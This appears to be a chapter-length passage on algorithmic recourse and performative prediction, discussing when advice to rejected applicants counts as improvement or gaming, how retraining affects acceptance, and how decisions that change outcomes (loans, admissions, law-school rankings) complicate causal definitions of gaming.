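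## Advice to rejected applicants and the retrained model

A company that rejects an applicant may also tell her what to change before she applies again. Such advice is usually called algorithmic recourse. In the examples so far, people worked out for themselves how to respond to a classifier. Here the company recommends the response, so it has to distinguish improvement from gaming before anyone acts. The company will probably also retrain its model on data that include people who took the advice, and the retrained model may reject them.

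### Three kinds of advice

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe the most similar set of features that the model would have accepted. These explanations can help people understand or contest a decision, but they can be poor guides to action. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a bank that lends if

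salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ 225,000.

Suppose a lender adds an applicant's salary to five times her savings and accepts her if the total is at least 225,000. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 scores 200,000 and is rejected. A counterfactual explanation might be that she would be accepted if she earned 100,000 or had 30,000 in savings. If people save 30 per cent of their salary, however, a raise to 85,000 would also add 3,000 to her savings, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. Causal recourse includes such knock-on effects when searching for the action that would get her accepted with the least effort.

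Neither method considers whether she will repay. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, therefore look for the cheapest action that makes a person qualified. For someone with features x, the three kinds of advice are:

- counterfactual explanation: the cheapest x′ for which Ŷ(x′) = 1
- causal recourse: the cheapest action a for which P(Ŷ = 1 after a | x) ≥ t
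- improvement-focused recourse: the cheapest action a for which P(Y = 1 after a | x) ≥ t

Here Ŷ = 1 means the model accepts her, Y = 1 means she is qualified, and t is the target chance of success. Causal and improvement-focused recourse each have two versions. The individual version uses everything known about the applicant, while the group version uses the average effect on people who match her on the features that the action can't change.

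Suppose a hospital turns away visitors if a model predicts they have Covid. A visitor could take cough drops to hide a symptom, which might change the prediction, or get vaccinated, which lowers the risk of infection. Among methods for advising people the model rejects, only improvement-focused recourse rules out the cough drops, because they don't lower the risk of infection.

One simulated dataset in the 2022 experiments concerned programmers. The only advice applicants got from counterfactual explanations and causal recourse was to work on their GitHub profiles, and almost none became qualified. The advice from improvement-focused recourse was to get a degree or more experience, which worked but took more effort. In another dataset, every feature was a cause of being qualified, so gaming was impossible. Even so, only about half of the people who followed causal recourse became qualified,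 because the action that took the least effort raised their chance of being qualified only to the threshold of 50 per cent.

Becoming qualified usually leads to acceptance too. Suppose people who follow some advice have a 95 per cent chance of being qualified, and the model's forecasts for them are right on average, so their average forecast is 0.95. If the model accepts a share η of them, that average can be at most η + 0.5 × (1 − η), because rejected people have forecasts of at most 0.5. So η must be at least 0.9.

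Improvement-focused advice is less useful to an applicant who is already qualified and wants to contest a wrong decision. König and colleagues suggest also giving such people ordinary explanations, for instance that the model would have predicted a lower Covid risk if they came from another country.

### Performative validity

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, ask whether advice still works after many people have followed it. In their main example, a company's past data show that good software engineers tend to have either a master's degree or a lot of GitHub activity. The company could tell rejected applicants to get the degree or to make regular commits (recorded changes to code). People learn something from a degree, so a retrained model will probably keep rewarding it. But some tools generate commits automatically every day. If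 many applicants use these tools, commits no longer indicate skill, and the retrained model may ignore them.

The company could promise to accept everyone who follows its advice, whatever the retrained model predicts. But the 2022 paper points out that if the advice doesn't make people qualified, this is a promise to misclassify them.

Advice is performatively valid for a group of people if

Ŷ_new(x) ≥ Ŷ_old(x)

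for all features x in that group. Ŷ_new is the best possible model for a mixture of the original data and data on people who followed the advice, and the inequality must hold whatever the proportions of the mixture. The bar stays the same. In other words, retraining must not turn an acceptance into a rejection.

König and colleagues prove that advice is valid if knowing whether a person acted on it doesn't help us predict her outcome once we know her new features. When there are no hidden common causes, this condition can fail only if the advice changes an effect of the outcome, or if an effect of the outcome influenced who got the advice or what it was.

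### Changing an effect of the outcome

Suppose patients in a closed psychiatric ward can apply to spend a day outside, and a model predicts whether they would be safe. It uses a general score G and the result E of a short examination on the day. Let

- G := U_G
- Y := G + U_Y
- E := Y + U_E

where the noise terms are independent draws from a standard bell curve. Higher values mean safer, and a patient is safe if Y is at least 0. U_Y might include the weather, and U_E the choice of examination questions.

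Given both scores, the chance that a patient is safe is Φ((G + E)/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a bar of 50 per cent, the model accepts patients if G + E ≥ 0. Suppose the advice to rejected patients is to improve their examination answers just enough to bring G + E up to 0. Following it doesn't make anyone safer. Among patients who choose their answers this way, only G still carries information about safety, so on a new day their chance of being safe is Φ(G).

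| General score | Examination score | Chance of being safe, by the original model | Actual chance on a new day | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 → 1 | 50% | 16% | Rejects |
| +1 | −2 → −1 | 50% | 84% | Accepts |

About 80 per cent of the patients the original model rejects have a general score below zero. If they all follow the advice, the retrained model rejects them again. The other 20 per cent were mostly unlucky on the day of their first examination.

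The result is worse if the weather and the other unobserved influences stay the same. Every rejected patient then has the same chance of being safe as when she was rejected, which was below 50 per cent, so the retrained model rejects everyone who followed the advice.

### Advice that changes only causes

Another example from König and colleagues shows that advice can fail even if it changes only a cause. Qualification depends on whether a person has a degree and on her autonomy, an unobserved trait that is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without one are active only if they are qualified. Among 200 applicants, half of them with degrees, we would expect:

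| | Applicants | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, active on GitHub | 100 | 55 |
| No degree, active on GitHub | 45 | 45 |
| No degree, not active | 55 | 0 |

With a bar of 50 per cent, the company rejects only the last group, and it advises them to get a degree. Suppose 25 of them do, and become active on GitHub like everyone else with a degree. They were inactive before, so their autonomy is at most 0.55, and the degree qualifies only the 18 per cent whose autonomy is between 0.45 and 0.55, which is four or five people. The share of degree holders who are qualified falls from 55 to 47.6 per cent, and the retrained model rejects all 125, including the hundred who had degrees from the start. The same would have happened if only sixteen people had followed the advice.

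Whether a company would give this advice depends on which version of improvement-focused recourse it uses. With the individual version, it would estimate that a degree gives a rejected applicant only an 18 per cent chance of being qualified, so it wouldn't recommend one unless its target were that low. With the group version, it would use the average for the whole population, 55 per cent, and could recommend the degree if its target were no higher than that.

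Advice that changes only causes is valid if the unobserved influences on the outcome and its effects are redrawn before a person reapplies, because whatever her old features revealed about those influences is then out of date. If the influences persist, the advice is still valid when the new features reveal as much about them as the old ones did. More exactly, we must be able to write each effect as a function of the observed causes and one combined noise term, and to recover that term from the features. In the ward example, that term is U_Y + U_E, which always equals E − G. A treatment that raised a patient's general score would raise her examination score by the same amount, leaving the difference unchanged. The hiring example doesn't meet this condition, because GitHub activity reveals nothing about the autonomy of people with degrees.

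A company can also avoid the problem by leaving effects of the outcome out of its model and its advice, but its predictions may then be much less accurate.

### Acceptance after retraining

König and colleagues simulated what happens when rejected applicants follow each kind of advice and the company retrains its model on data in which these applicants make up a third. They used five artificial datasets and one based on college admissions. Each dataset has one cause and one effect of the outcome. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of these applicants whom the model accepts.

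| How the data arise | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse, individual | Causal recourse, group | Improvement-focused, either version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, noise added | −94 | −93 | −90 | 0 |
| Linear, noise multiplied | −85 | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Non-linear, noise added | −88 | −87 | −87 | 0 |
| Non-linear, noise multiplied | −1 | −16 | −1 | 0 |
| Linear with noise added, then cubed | −98 | −98 | −98 | 0 |
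| College admissions | −81 | −81 | −79 | 0 |

A fall of 98 points means that the original model accepted at least 98 per cent of the people who followed the advice, and the retrained model accepted at most 2 per cent of them. In the fourth row, people who followed a counterfactual explanation were 16 points less likely to be qualified than others with the same features had been, but this rarely changed the decision.

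The acceptance rate for improvement-focused advice held up even in datasets where the theory doesn't guarantee it. With the cubed data, people who followed the individual version were on average 21 points more likely to be qualified than their new features had previously indicated. This is probably because that version recommends an action only when it is likely to help the person.

König and colleagues always set a lower cost for changing the effect than for changing the cause. The experiments therefore show what happens when advice targets effects, but not how often a real lender's advice would do so. The college example is also odd, because it treats one feature as an effect of first-year grades, which students get only after admission. The feature may instead reflect an ability that also affects those grades.

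### Retraining to a stable point

Avasarala and colleagues let the advice pursue a higher prediction and rely on retraining to make gaming less attractive. Their model predicts a score by adding up features with weights w. The recommended action is the one that raises this score most after subtracting its cost, which is quadratic and divided by a number κ. A larger κ makes changes cheaper. With K for the matrix of costs and C for the contribution matrix, which adds up the effects of each feature on the others, the best action is

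a = (κ/2) K⁻¹ C w.

The person's own features don't appear in this formula, so everyone gets the same advice.

The aim is a performatively stable model, one that doesn't change when it is retrained on people's responses to it. A small invented example shows how this can reduce gaming. A single feature and the outcome both average zero, and the outcome is one unit higher for each extra unit of the feature, so the feature's weight w starts at 1. If raising the feature by a takes effort a²/κ, everyone raises it by κw/2.

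If the feature is a cause, the outcome rises by the same amount and retraining leaves the weight at 1. If it is a proxy, the outcome doesn't change, and retraining sets the weight to 1/(1 + a²). With κ = 2, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.8, and eventually settles at 0.68. With κ = 10, it never settles and ends up alternating between about 0.96 and 0.04, because people game the proxy heavily when its weight is high and stop when the weight falls.

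The proxy loses weight in this example only because the model has no constant term. Everyone makes the same change, so a model with a constant term could lower that term and keep the proxy's weight at 1. Avasarala and colleagues' model also has no constant term, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain if they added one.

They tested their method on simulated loan applications with seven features and on records of credit card clients in Taiwan, condensed into six features. On the Taiwanese data, full retraining settled within a few rounds for every κ they tried. On the loan data, it settled for small values of κ but not for 5, 10 or 15. Adjusting the weights in small steps gave steadier progress on both. Their guarantee that retraining will settle applies only when κ is below about 0.00000001, so it is of little use for these cases.

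Avasarala and colleagues' stable model had a lower loss than one trained without regard to people's responses, and its relative advantage grew with κ. It was also close to the best model they could find by searching. They conclude that their approach reduces incentives to manipulate non-causal features, but they don't report how much weight shifted away from those features. The datasets are also poorly suited to testing this conclusion, because every feature in the loan data is a direct or indirect cause of the outcome, and the outcomes in the Taiwanese data are scores that a fitted model calculated from the features.

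### What the adviser has to know

Both approaches need a causal diagram. König and colleagues assume one without loops or hidden common causes. The group versions of recourse need only this diagram and ordinary data, while the individual versions also need the equations relating the variables. In their simulations, König and colleagues used the equations that generated the data, except for college admissions, where they fitted equations to an assumed diagram. Avasarala and colleagues also take the diagram's arrows as given, estimate their strengths by regression, and leave uncertainty about the diagram to future work.

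Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) show in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that, without knowing the true equations, nobody can guarantee acceptance even by a fixed model. They therefore propose methods that succeed with high probability.

A hidden common cause can make advice fail even when every feature in the model is a cause of the outcome. In the earlier example where talent affects both practice and skill, the share of skilled people among those who practise a lot fell from 80 to 50 per cent once everyone practised a lot. A company that required at least a 60 per cent chance of being skilled would have recommended practice and then rejected everyone who followed the advice.

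A company that doubts its diagram can keep a record of who followed its advice. If those applicants are qualified less often than other people with the same features, retraining will lower the prediction for everyone with those features. The company can make this comparison without a diagram, but only after some applicants have followed the advice and it has seen whether they were qualified.

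## Decisions that make their recipients qualified

The diagrams so far have arrows from a person's features to the decision, but none from the decision to the true outcome. Yet a loan can keep a firm in business, and a university place can turn someone into an engineer. Once we add that arrow, the causal account has some strange implications.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to firms that will still be solvent in a year. One small firm has an 0.8 chance of staying solvent if it gets the loan and an 0.6 chance if it doesn't, because the money would carry it through a bad season. The bank is about to refuse, so the owner forges an order from a large customer, and the bank lends. The diagram now contains the chain

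forged order → decision → solvency.

The order is an indirect cause of the true outcome, and forging it raises the firm's chance of staying solvent by 0.2. By the causal test, the owner has improved. If a hundred such owners forge orders, we expect 20 more firms to survive, so I(f) is 0.2 and the bank's rule incentivizes improvement.

The measure also goes wrong when nobody adapts, because I(f) subtracts the average outcome without the classifier. If the bank used to lend to nobody and now lends to every firm like this one, I(f) is again 0.2, although no owner has done anything.

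### Outcome performativity

Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study cases in which a prediction or decision changes the outcome it is about. In their model a person has fixed features x, the designer chooses a decision ŷ, and the outcome is then good with probability p\*(x, ŷ). For the small firm, p\*(x, 1) = 0.8 and p\*(x, 0) = 0.6. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, write the same quantity as

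E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

where "do" stands for an intervention. One of their examples is a lender that charges people more if it expects them to default, which makes them more likely to default.

Kim and Perdomo note that their model doesn't cover strategic classification, because nobody's features change in it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say the two settings are complementary, because in strategic classification people's features change while the relation between features and outcomes stays the same, whereas in their own setting the relation changes and the features don't. This contrast isn't quite accurate, because gaming a proxy also changes the relation. A clearer test is whether a different decision would change the outcome of someone whose features stayed the same.

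A decision can change outcomes at the same time as people change their features to influence it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a bank whose high interest rates push some customers into default, while other customers change their payment patterns to look safer. The bank might be able to account for the effect of its rates by making a separate prediction for each rate, but that wouldn't stop customers from changing their features. The forged order combines the two effects, since the owner changes a feature, which changes the decision, which changes the outcome.

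When decisions affect outcomes, the most accurate decision isn't always the one that does the most good. A weaker firm might have a 0.3 chance of staying solvent with a loan and a 0.1 chance without one. The bank would be right 90 per cent of the time if it predicted failure and refused, and only 30 per cent of the time if it predicted success and lent, but lending would triple the firm's chance of survival. Kim and Perdomo call the aim of predicting outcomes accurately "forecasting" and the aim of improving them "steering". They prove that a designer can learn a single model that gives near-optimal decisions for many aims, provided she has data from a period when she made decisions at random.

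### Testing for an effect of the decision

A bank can't tell whether its loans keep firms solvent by comparing the firms it accepted with those it refused, because the accepted firms already looked stronger. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose temporarily replacing the bank's predictions with coin tosses. The bank would then wait for the outcomes and use a standard statistical test to check whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain.

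If α₁ is the share of good outcomes with a loan and α₀ the share without, they estimate that each group needs

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

people, where 3.841 is the cutoff for significance at the 5 per cent level. For 0.8 and 0.6 this gives about 40 firms per group. For 0.62 and 0.6 it gives about 4,600. These figures are optimistic, because the formula finds the size at which a typical result only just reaches significance, so about half of such experiments would miss the effect. To detect the difference between 0.8 and 0.6 four times out of five, the bank would need about 80 firms per group.

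Gower-Winter and Krempl first tried the method on ordinary datasets to which they had added artificial effects of this kind. It worked well when the effects or the samples were large. They found no dataset collected to study outcome performativity, so they tested the method on real records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's data (p = 0.87). The effect for men was tiny, and the method detected it in only 52 per cent of random samples of 100,000. Clicks were very rare, which made the effect harder to find. When they balanced the men's data so that half the records were clicks, the method detected the effect in 23 per cent of samples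 of 1,000, up from 5 per cent.

This is modest evidence for the method, since the position of a jacket on a page isn't a prediction about anyone. The test can also miss real effects. If loans save some firms and lead equally many others to expand until they fail, the two groups will look the same. To run the test, a bank would also have to refuse some good firms, lend to some bad ones, and wait a year for the results.

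### Leaving out the effect of the decision

An obvious repair is to count only the effects of an adaptation that don't run through the decision. This path-specific effect is how much the outcome would have changed if the person had adapted but the decision had stayed the same. If the bank had refused the small firm anyway, the forged order would have left its chance of staying solvent at 0.6. The forgery raises the prediction but affects the firm's solvency only through the bank's decision, so it now counts as gaming.

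The repair works less well when admission itself would make a student qualified. Suppose a university wants to admit people who will be competent engineers in five years. A student has a 0.8 chance of becoming one if the university admits her and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't. She pays a coach to help her present her real achievements better, and she gets in. The coaching didn't improve her engineering, so the repaired test puts her in the same category as the forger. The test leaves out the 0.7 increase in her chance of becoming competent that comes from admission, even though the university exists to produce such gains.

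It also matters which decision we hold fixed. Suppose another student spends the summer learning the calculus that the course relies on. This raises her chance of becoming an engineer from 0.5 to 0.8 if the university admits her, but makes no difference if it rejects her, because she would then never use the calculus.

| Adaptation | Chance if refused | Chance if accepted | Full effect of adapting and getting in | Effect with refusal held fixed | Effect with acceptance held fixed |
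|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm forges an order | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.8 → 0.8 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Student hires a coach | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.8 → 0.8 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Student learns calculus | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.8 | +0.7 | 0 | +0.3 |

If we hold refusal fixed, learning calculus counts as gaming, which is absurd. The problem is worse for outcomes that can't happen after a refusal, such as graduating from this university or repaying this loan. Holding acceptance fixed is therefore better, but it still doesn't distinguish the coached student from the forger. The obvious difference is that only the forger lied, and neither version of the test takes lying into account.

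A borrower whose interest rate affects her repayment is another hard case. Say she has a 70 per cent chance of repaying at a rate of 30 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance at 15 per cent. The bank offers the lower rate to people it considers safe, and she gets it by opening new credit cards to lower her credit utilisation. With the rate held fixed, the new cards don't change her chance of repaying, so she has gamed the bank. But the lower rate raises that chance to 90 per cent, which is what the bank predicts for safe borrowers. The bank does better too. If borrowers who default pay nothing back, a loan of 1,000 returns an average of 0.7 × 1,300 = 910 at the higher rate and 0.9 × 1,150 = 1,035 at the lower one.

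If she had not opened the cards, the bank would have charged her 30 per cent, seen people like her default 30 per cent of the time, and concluded that it was right about them. Retraining would then not change the bank's model. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares such stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them even when another model would do better.

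The repaired test is useful for telling whether a person has changed in a way that matters apart from the decision. But an adaptation that fails the test may still leave everyone better off.

### What "qualified" means

These cases are confusing partly because "qualified" can mean several things once decisions affect outcomes. In Kim and Perdomo's notation, with a required chance of success t, a person may be

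- qualified now: p\*(x, 0) ≥ t
- qualified if accepted: p\*(x, 1) ≥ t
- among those who gain most from acceptance: p\*(x, 1) − p\*(x, 0) is larger than for other people.

Suppose the bank requires a 75 per cent chance of staying solvent, and three firms apply.

| Firm | Chance if refused | Chance with the loan | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established firm | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Forger's firm | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
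| Struggling firm | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Only the established firm is qualified now. With the loan, the forger's firm would be qualified too. The struggling firm would not be qualified even with the loan, but it would gain the most from it. A bank that wants its money back should look at a firm's chance with the loan, while a public fund set up to save firms should look at how much the loan raises that chance. An employer who needs someone to start work tomorrow should look at who is qualified now.

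The forger obtained a loan that the bank should have given him anyway if the bar is 75 per cent, but should have refused if it is 85 per cent. The forgery raises the firm's chance of staying solvent by 0.2 in both cases, so we can't tell from the size of that effect whether the bank made a mistake by lending.

The bank could easily confuse these senses. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that the relation between features and outcomes in past data depends on the decisions people received. If loan officers used to lend to half of the firms like the forger's, 70 per cent of those firms stayed solvent (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6). A model trained on those records would predict 70 per cent, and the bank would turn the firm down, although the firm would have an 80 per cent chance of staying solvent with the loan.

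Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend recording each decision and using it as an input to the model, but this isn't always enough. If a fixed rule made all the past decisions, firms with the same features always got the same decision, and it may be impossible to separate the effect of the loan from the effect of the features. Some randomness in past decisions solves the problem. It can also help if the decision is yes or no while the effect of the features is smooth, because a sudden jump in outcomes at the bar for approval must then come from the decision.

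### Experiments on credit terms

Lenders usually charge riskier people more, and people who accept high rates may be riskier in ways that lenders can't see. In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) tested whether the terms themselves affect repayment. They ran an experiment with a South African lender that typically charged 200 per cent interest a year. The lender offered loans at randomly chosen rates by letter to about 58,000 former clients, and 4,348 of them took one out. After approving a loan, the lender often surprised the client with a lower rate than the one in the letter. It also promised a randomly chosen 47 per cent of clients the same low rate on any loans over the following year, as long as they kept up their repayments. Karlan and Zinman could therefore compare people who had accepted the same offer but ended up with different terms.

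The rate on the current loan made little difference. Cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point reduced the share of months in arrears by about 3 per cent, and this result was only marginally significant. The promise of cheap future loans reduced default much more, by 13 to 21 per cent depending on the measure. The promise left the payments on the current loan unchanged, so it must have worked by giving borrowers more reason to repay.

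In an earlier version of the paper, Karlan and Zinman (2007) explain why a higher current rate could either reduce or increase repayment. A higher rate makes a loan harder to repay and gives the borrower less to gain by working for the money. But someone with several debts may pay off the one with the highest rate first, in which case a lender that lowers its rate may be repaid later.

Aydın (2024), in *Forbearance vs. Interest Rates*, found a clearer effect in an experiment with 20,944 borrowers in Türkiye who had fallen behind on their loans. The bank cut everyone's interest rate, but cut it further for a random half, who paid an average of 11.2 per cent a year instead of 15.0. After six months, 32 per cent of all borrowers had defaulted, and the default rate was 3.15 percentage points lower in the group with the larger cut. A smaller difference remained throughout the 15 months of the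 study. The bank also let some borrowers pay only interest for three months. This reduced their immediate payments by about twice as much as the larger rate cut did, but it only delayed default, and by the ninth month their default rate had risen to match that of the other borrowers.

Aydın concludes that many borrowers weigh what they still owe, rather than defaulting only when they run out of cash. Cutting future payments by a dollar prevented about as much default as cutting immediate payments by 30 cents. If Aydın is right, whether a borrower is "able to repay" depends partly on whether the bank's terms make repaying worthwhile for her.

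Even the source of an offer may affect whether borrowers repay. *How do Borrowers Respond to a Debt Moratorium?* describes an experiment in which a large consumer lender in India let borrowers postpone payments. Borrowers who were behind on their loans were 4 percentage points less likely to default when the offer came from the lender, but no less likely when it came from the regulator.

Credit terms therefore do affect default, but much less than in the example of the borrower with the new cards, where halving the interest rate cut default by 20 points. Most people who trick a bank into giving them a better rate probably remain about as risky as before.

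### Students at the admission cutoff

Admission cutoffs allow the same kind of comparison as the pass mark of a high school exit exam. Zimmerman (2014), in *The Returns to College Admission for Academically Marginal Students*, studied applicants to a large public university in Florida with a minimum grade for admission. Students just above the threshold were much more likely than those just below it to attend any university. Between 8 and 14 years after leaving school, students who got in because they were just above the threshold earned 22 per cent more than they otherwise would have.

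Students on either side of the threshold were about equally qualified when they applied, so the difference in earnings must come from the decision and what followed it. If a student just below the threshold had talked a teacher into raising her grade, we would expect her to earn about 22 per cent more as a result. This would be improvement under the original causal test, if the true outcome is earnings, but gaming under the repaired test. Higher earnings wouldn't prove that she had become more able, since employers may also pay for the degree as a signal.

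Later studies also find large gains. NBER's *New Evidence on the Returns to Attending College* (2024) summarises a study that used admission cutoffs at public universities in Texas. According to the study's abstract, which appears on the same web page as *The Heterogeneous Effects of College Education* (2024), students who only just got in earned an annual return of 19 to 23 per cent on their investment in university. The return to society as a whole, which bears more of the cost, was 10 to 12 per cent. The gains came mainly from students who would not otherwise have gone to a four-year university. Admission made much less difference to those who would have gone to another one.

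Some evidence also suggests that the students who gain most aren't the ones with the best records. *Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity* (2024) examines a University of California policy that helped students near the top of their own high school class. Among applicants from disadvantaged schools who barely qualified, the policy led more than 10 per cent to enrol at a selective campus instead of a less selective public college. Their average admission test score was at the 14th percentile among their new classmates, but they graduated earlier than they would have elsewhere and earned more in their late twenties. They appear to have gained more from attending a more selective university than higher-scoring students do on average, so a university that ranked applicants by test score would have rejected many of the people it could help most.

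## Outcomes defined by the way they are measured

A student can't graduate from a university that rejected her, so that outcome depends partly on the university's decision. A law school's place in a magazine's ranking depends even more closely on the magazine, which chooses a formula, uses it to score the schools, and orders them by score. Unless the magazine has miscalculated, a school it ranks tenth can't really be sixth.

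People accuse law schools of gaming the rankings, which is puzzling if gaming means raising the prediction without raising the true outcome. If the true outcome is the school's place in the rankings, any school that moves up has raised it, and so has not gamed the rankings by this definition.

### Symptoms, ingredients and scores

Recorded data can serve as indicators of an outcome for different reasons.

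- The outcome may cause the indicators, as measles causes a rash. A traveller who hides the rash under make-up still has measles.
- The indicators may make up the outcome. Researchers often combine income, education and neighbourhood into an index of socioeconomic status. A raise gives a person higher status, but higher status isn't something separate that then gives her a raise.
- The outcome may be the score itself, as with a place in a ranking.

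Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, describe the two kinds of model that researchers use for measles-like and status-like cases. In a reflective model, each indicator depends on something unobserved:

x_i = λ_i η + ε_i.

Here η might be how dominant a person is, and x_i her answer to a questionnaire item such as "I would make a good military leader". Then λ_i is how strongly the answer depends on dominance, and ε_i is everything else that affects the answer. Someone who wants a management job can say yes to this item without becoming more dominant.

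In a formative model the dependence runs the other way:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ.

Now η might be socioeconomic status, the x's might be income and education, and the γ's are their weights. The residual ζ captures aspects of status that the indicators miss. A ranking formula has no residual, so the indicators fully determine the score.

It isn't always clear which model is right, and Borsboom and colleagues leave the question open for mental disorders and their diagnostic criteria. Suppose a person with depression takes a sleeping pill. If her insomnia is an effect of the depression, the pill relieves a symptom but leaves the depression unchanged. If depression is just a group of problems that includes insomnia, the pill removes part of the depression.

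### Parts are not causes

It is tempting to treat the parts of an outcome as its causes. A structural causal model could contain the equation

status := 0.5 × income + 0.5 × education,

which looks just like an equation for a causal effect. But the dependence comes from arithmetic. Borsboom (2006) makes this point about principal component scores, which are weighted sums that summarise a set of indicators. The indicators "cause" these scores only in the sense that the answers on a test "cause" its total.

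The notation can't show the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that if an intervention only means setting a variable in an equation, being a kitten instead of a lizard counts as a cause of being warm-blooded. Some philosophers therefore also require that we can make sense of the change. This rules out the example, because nobody knows what it would mean to turn a lizard into a kitten.

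A different requirement matters for parts and wholes. Woodward says in *Downward Causation and Levels* that cause and effect must be suitably distinct variables. His test, set out in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, is whether each variable can be set to any of its values while the others are set to any of theirs. Turning a wheel moves its spokes, but the wheel's position doesn't cause a spoke's position, because nobody can turn the wheel and leave the spoke where it was without breaking something.

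The status index fails this test, as credit utilisation would, because nobody can change it without changing its components. Something outside the index can still cause higher status, such as an evening course that leads to a better job. But we can't sort income and education into causes and mere correlates of the index.

Nothing counts as gaming under the causal definition when the decision uses the same formula that defines the outcome. If Y = g(X) by definition and Ŷ = g(X), then anything that raises Ŷ raises Y by the same amount. A family that moves into a tiny flat in a rich neighbourhood to raise its index has therefore improved under this definition, whatever else the move does to it.

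This holds only if the decision and the outcome use the same formula. Suppose a classifier predicts status as 0.2 × income + 0.8 × education. Someone who gives up 2 units of income for 1 unit of education raises the prediction by 0.4 and lowers her actual status by 0.5. We can tell by arithmetic that she has gamed the classifier, without knowing anything about causes.

If five schools are ranked from 1 to 5, their average place is always 3, and one can rise only if another falls. When the outcome is a school's place in the ranking, the average change in the outcome, I(f), is zero whatever the schools do. By Miller and colleagues' definition, every ranking therefore incentivizes gaming, even though each school that rises has individually improved.

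All this assumes that we know which relations are definitions. Woodward uses definitions to limit in advance what can cause what. Baetu, in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, objects that this can leave rival explanations of an experiment untested. Experiments also may not reveal what is part of what. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed finding the parts of a mechanism by checking whether changing the part changes the whole and vice versa, but Kistler (2025) discusses the objection that the usual requirements on interventions make this impossible.

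The worry is reasonable for an outcome like total cholesterol. Treating it as the sum of HDL and LDL is a simplification, and a common formula for estimating LDL also counts a fifth of the triglycerides, another blood fat, towards the total. But the worry matters less for a ranking whose publisher discloses the formula.

### What law schools did

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder (2007), in *Rankings and Reactivity*, describe how American law schools responded to the annual ranking in *U.S. News & World Report*. Administrators analysed the formula to find the numbers they could change. Some schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some put applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, whose students' test scores the ranking did not count. Others gave their unemployed graduates temporary jobs so that they would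 count as employed.

We might call this gaming because the ranking is supposed to measure something else, such as the quality of a school's education. Espeland and Sauder use the word in roughly this way, to mean improving the numbers without improving what they are meant to measure. We might also call it gaming because a school broke the rules of measurement. The two reasons give different verdicts, as we can see if we suppose the ranking is meant to measure graduates' careers and add a school that simply lies.

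| Tactic | Does it help graduates' careers? | Does it break the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving graduates temporary jobs | Very little | Not if the ranking counts such jobs |
| Moving low-scoring students to a part-time programme | Probably not | No |
| Giving scholarships to high scorers | Perhaps, if they make better classmates | No |
| Reporting false test scores | Not directly | Yes |

The causal account applies again when the measured outcome is distinguished from a further target. For example, a temporary job raises the recorded employment rate but does little for a graduate's career, much as make-up hides a rash without treating the measles.

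It is hard to say what the target is. An applicant may care about her salary, a professor about research, and a state government about how many graduates stay to practise there. Moving scholarships to high scorers could serve one of these aims and harm another, so the verdict depends on who gets to choose the target.

A school's rank can also affect the target. Applicants and employers read the ranking, so a school that moves up by a trick may attract stronger students the next year and become a better school. Espeland and Sauder call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The same problem arises with the forged order that got a firm the loan it needed to survive.

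A place in a ranking can be a cause in this way even though a formula fixes it. Woodward (2011) argues in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that a property fixed by other properties can still have effects of its own, as long as it isn't identical with them. In the paper on downward causation, he adds that its effect must be determinate, or nearly so, in Spirtes and Scheines's sense. A ranking largely meets this condition, because applicants who see only that a school is tenth will respond in the same way however it got there. Socioeconomic status probably meets it less well, since a raise and a diploma that add equally to the index may have different effects on a person's health.

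Breaking the rules is a simpler complaint, and it doesn't require a further target. A runner who takes a shortcut in a marathon hasn't won, even if she crosses the line first, and we can say so without believing that marathons measure some deeper quality. The causal account can handle rule-breaking if we separate a school's reported figures from its true ones. The outcome is then the place that the true figures would earn, and a false report raises the school's published place without changing those figures. Some critics of formative models make a similar correction when they treat recorded income as a fallible indicator of actual income.

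However, most of the tactics that Espeland and Sauder describe were within the rules, so rule-breaking can't be the main reason for calling them gaming.

The charge of gaming could consistently be read as nothing more than annoyance that schools supply the numbers a magazine rewards, but then it is hard to understand why anyone would repair a ranking. Suppose a magazine starts counting part-time students because schools have been hiding their weaker students among them. If a place in the ranking meant nothing beyond the formula, the new formula couldn't correct the old one, but would only rank schools on something else. Borsboom and colleagues make the general point that we can be wrong about a quantity only if there is a fact of the matter about it.

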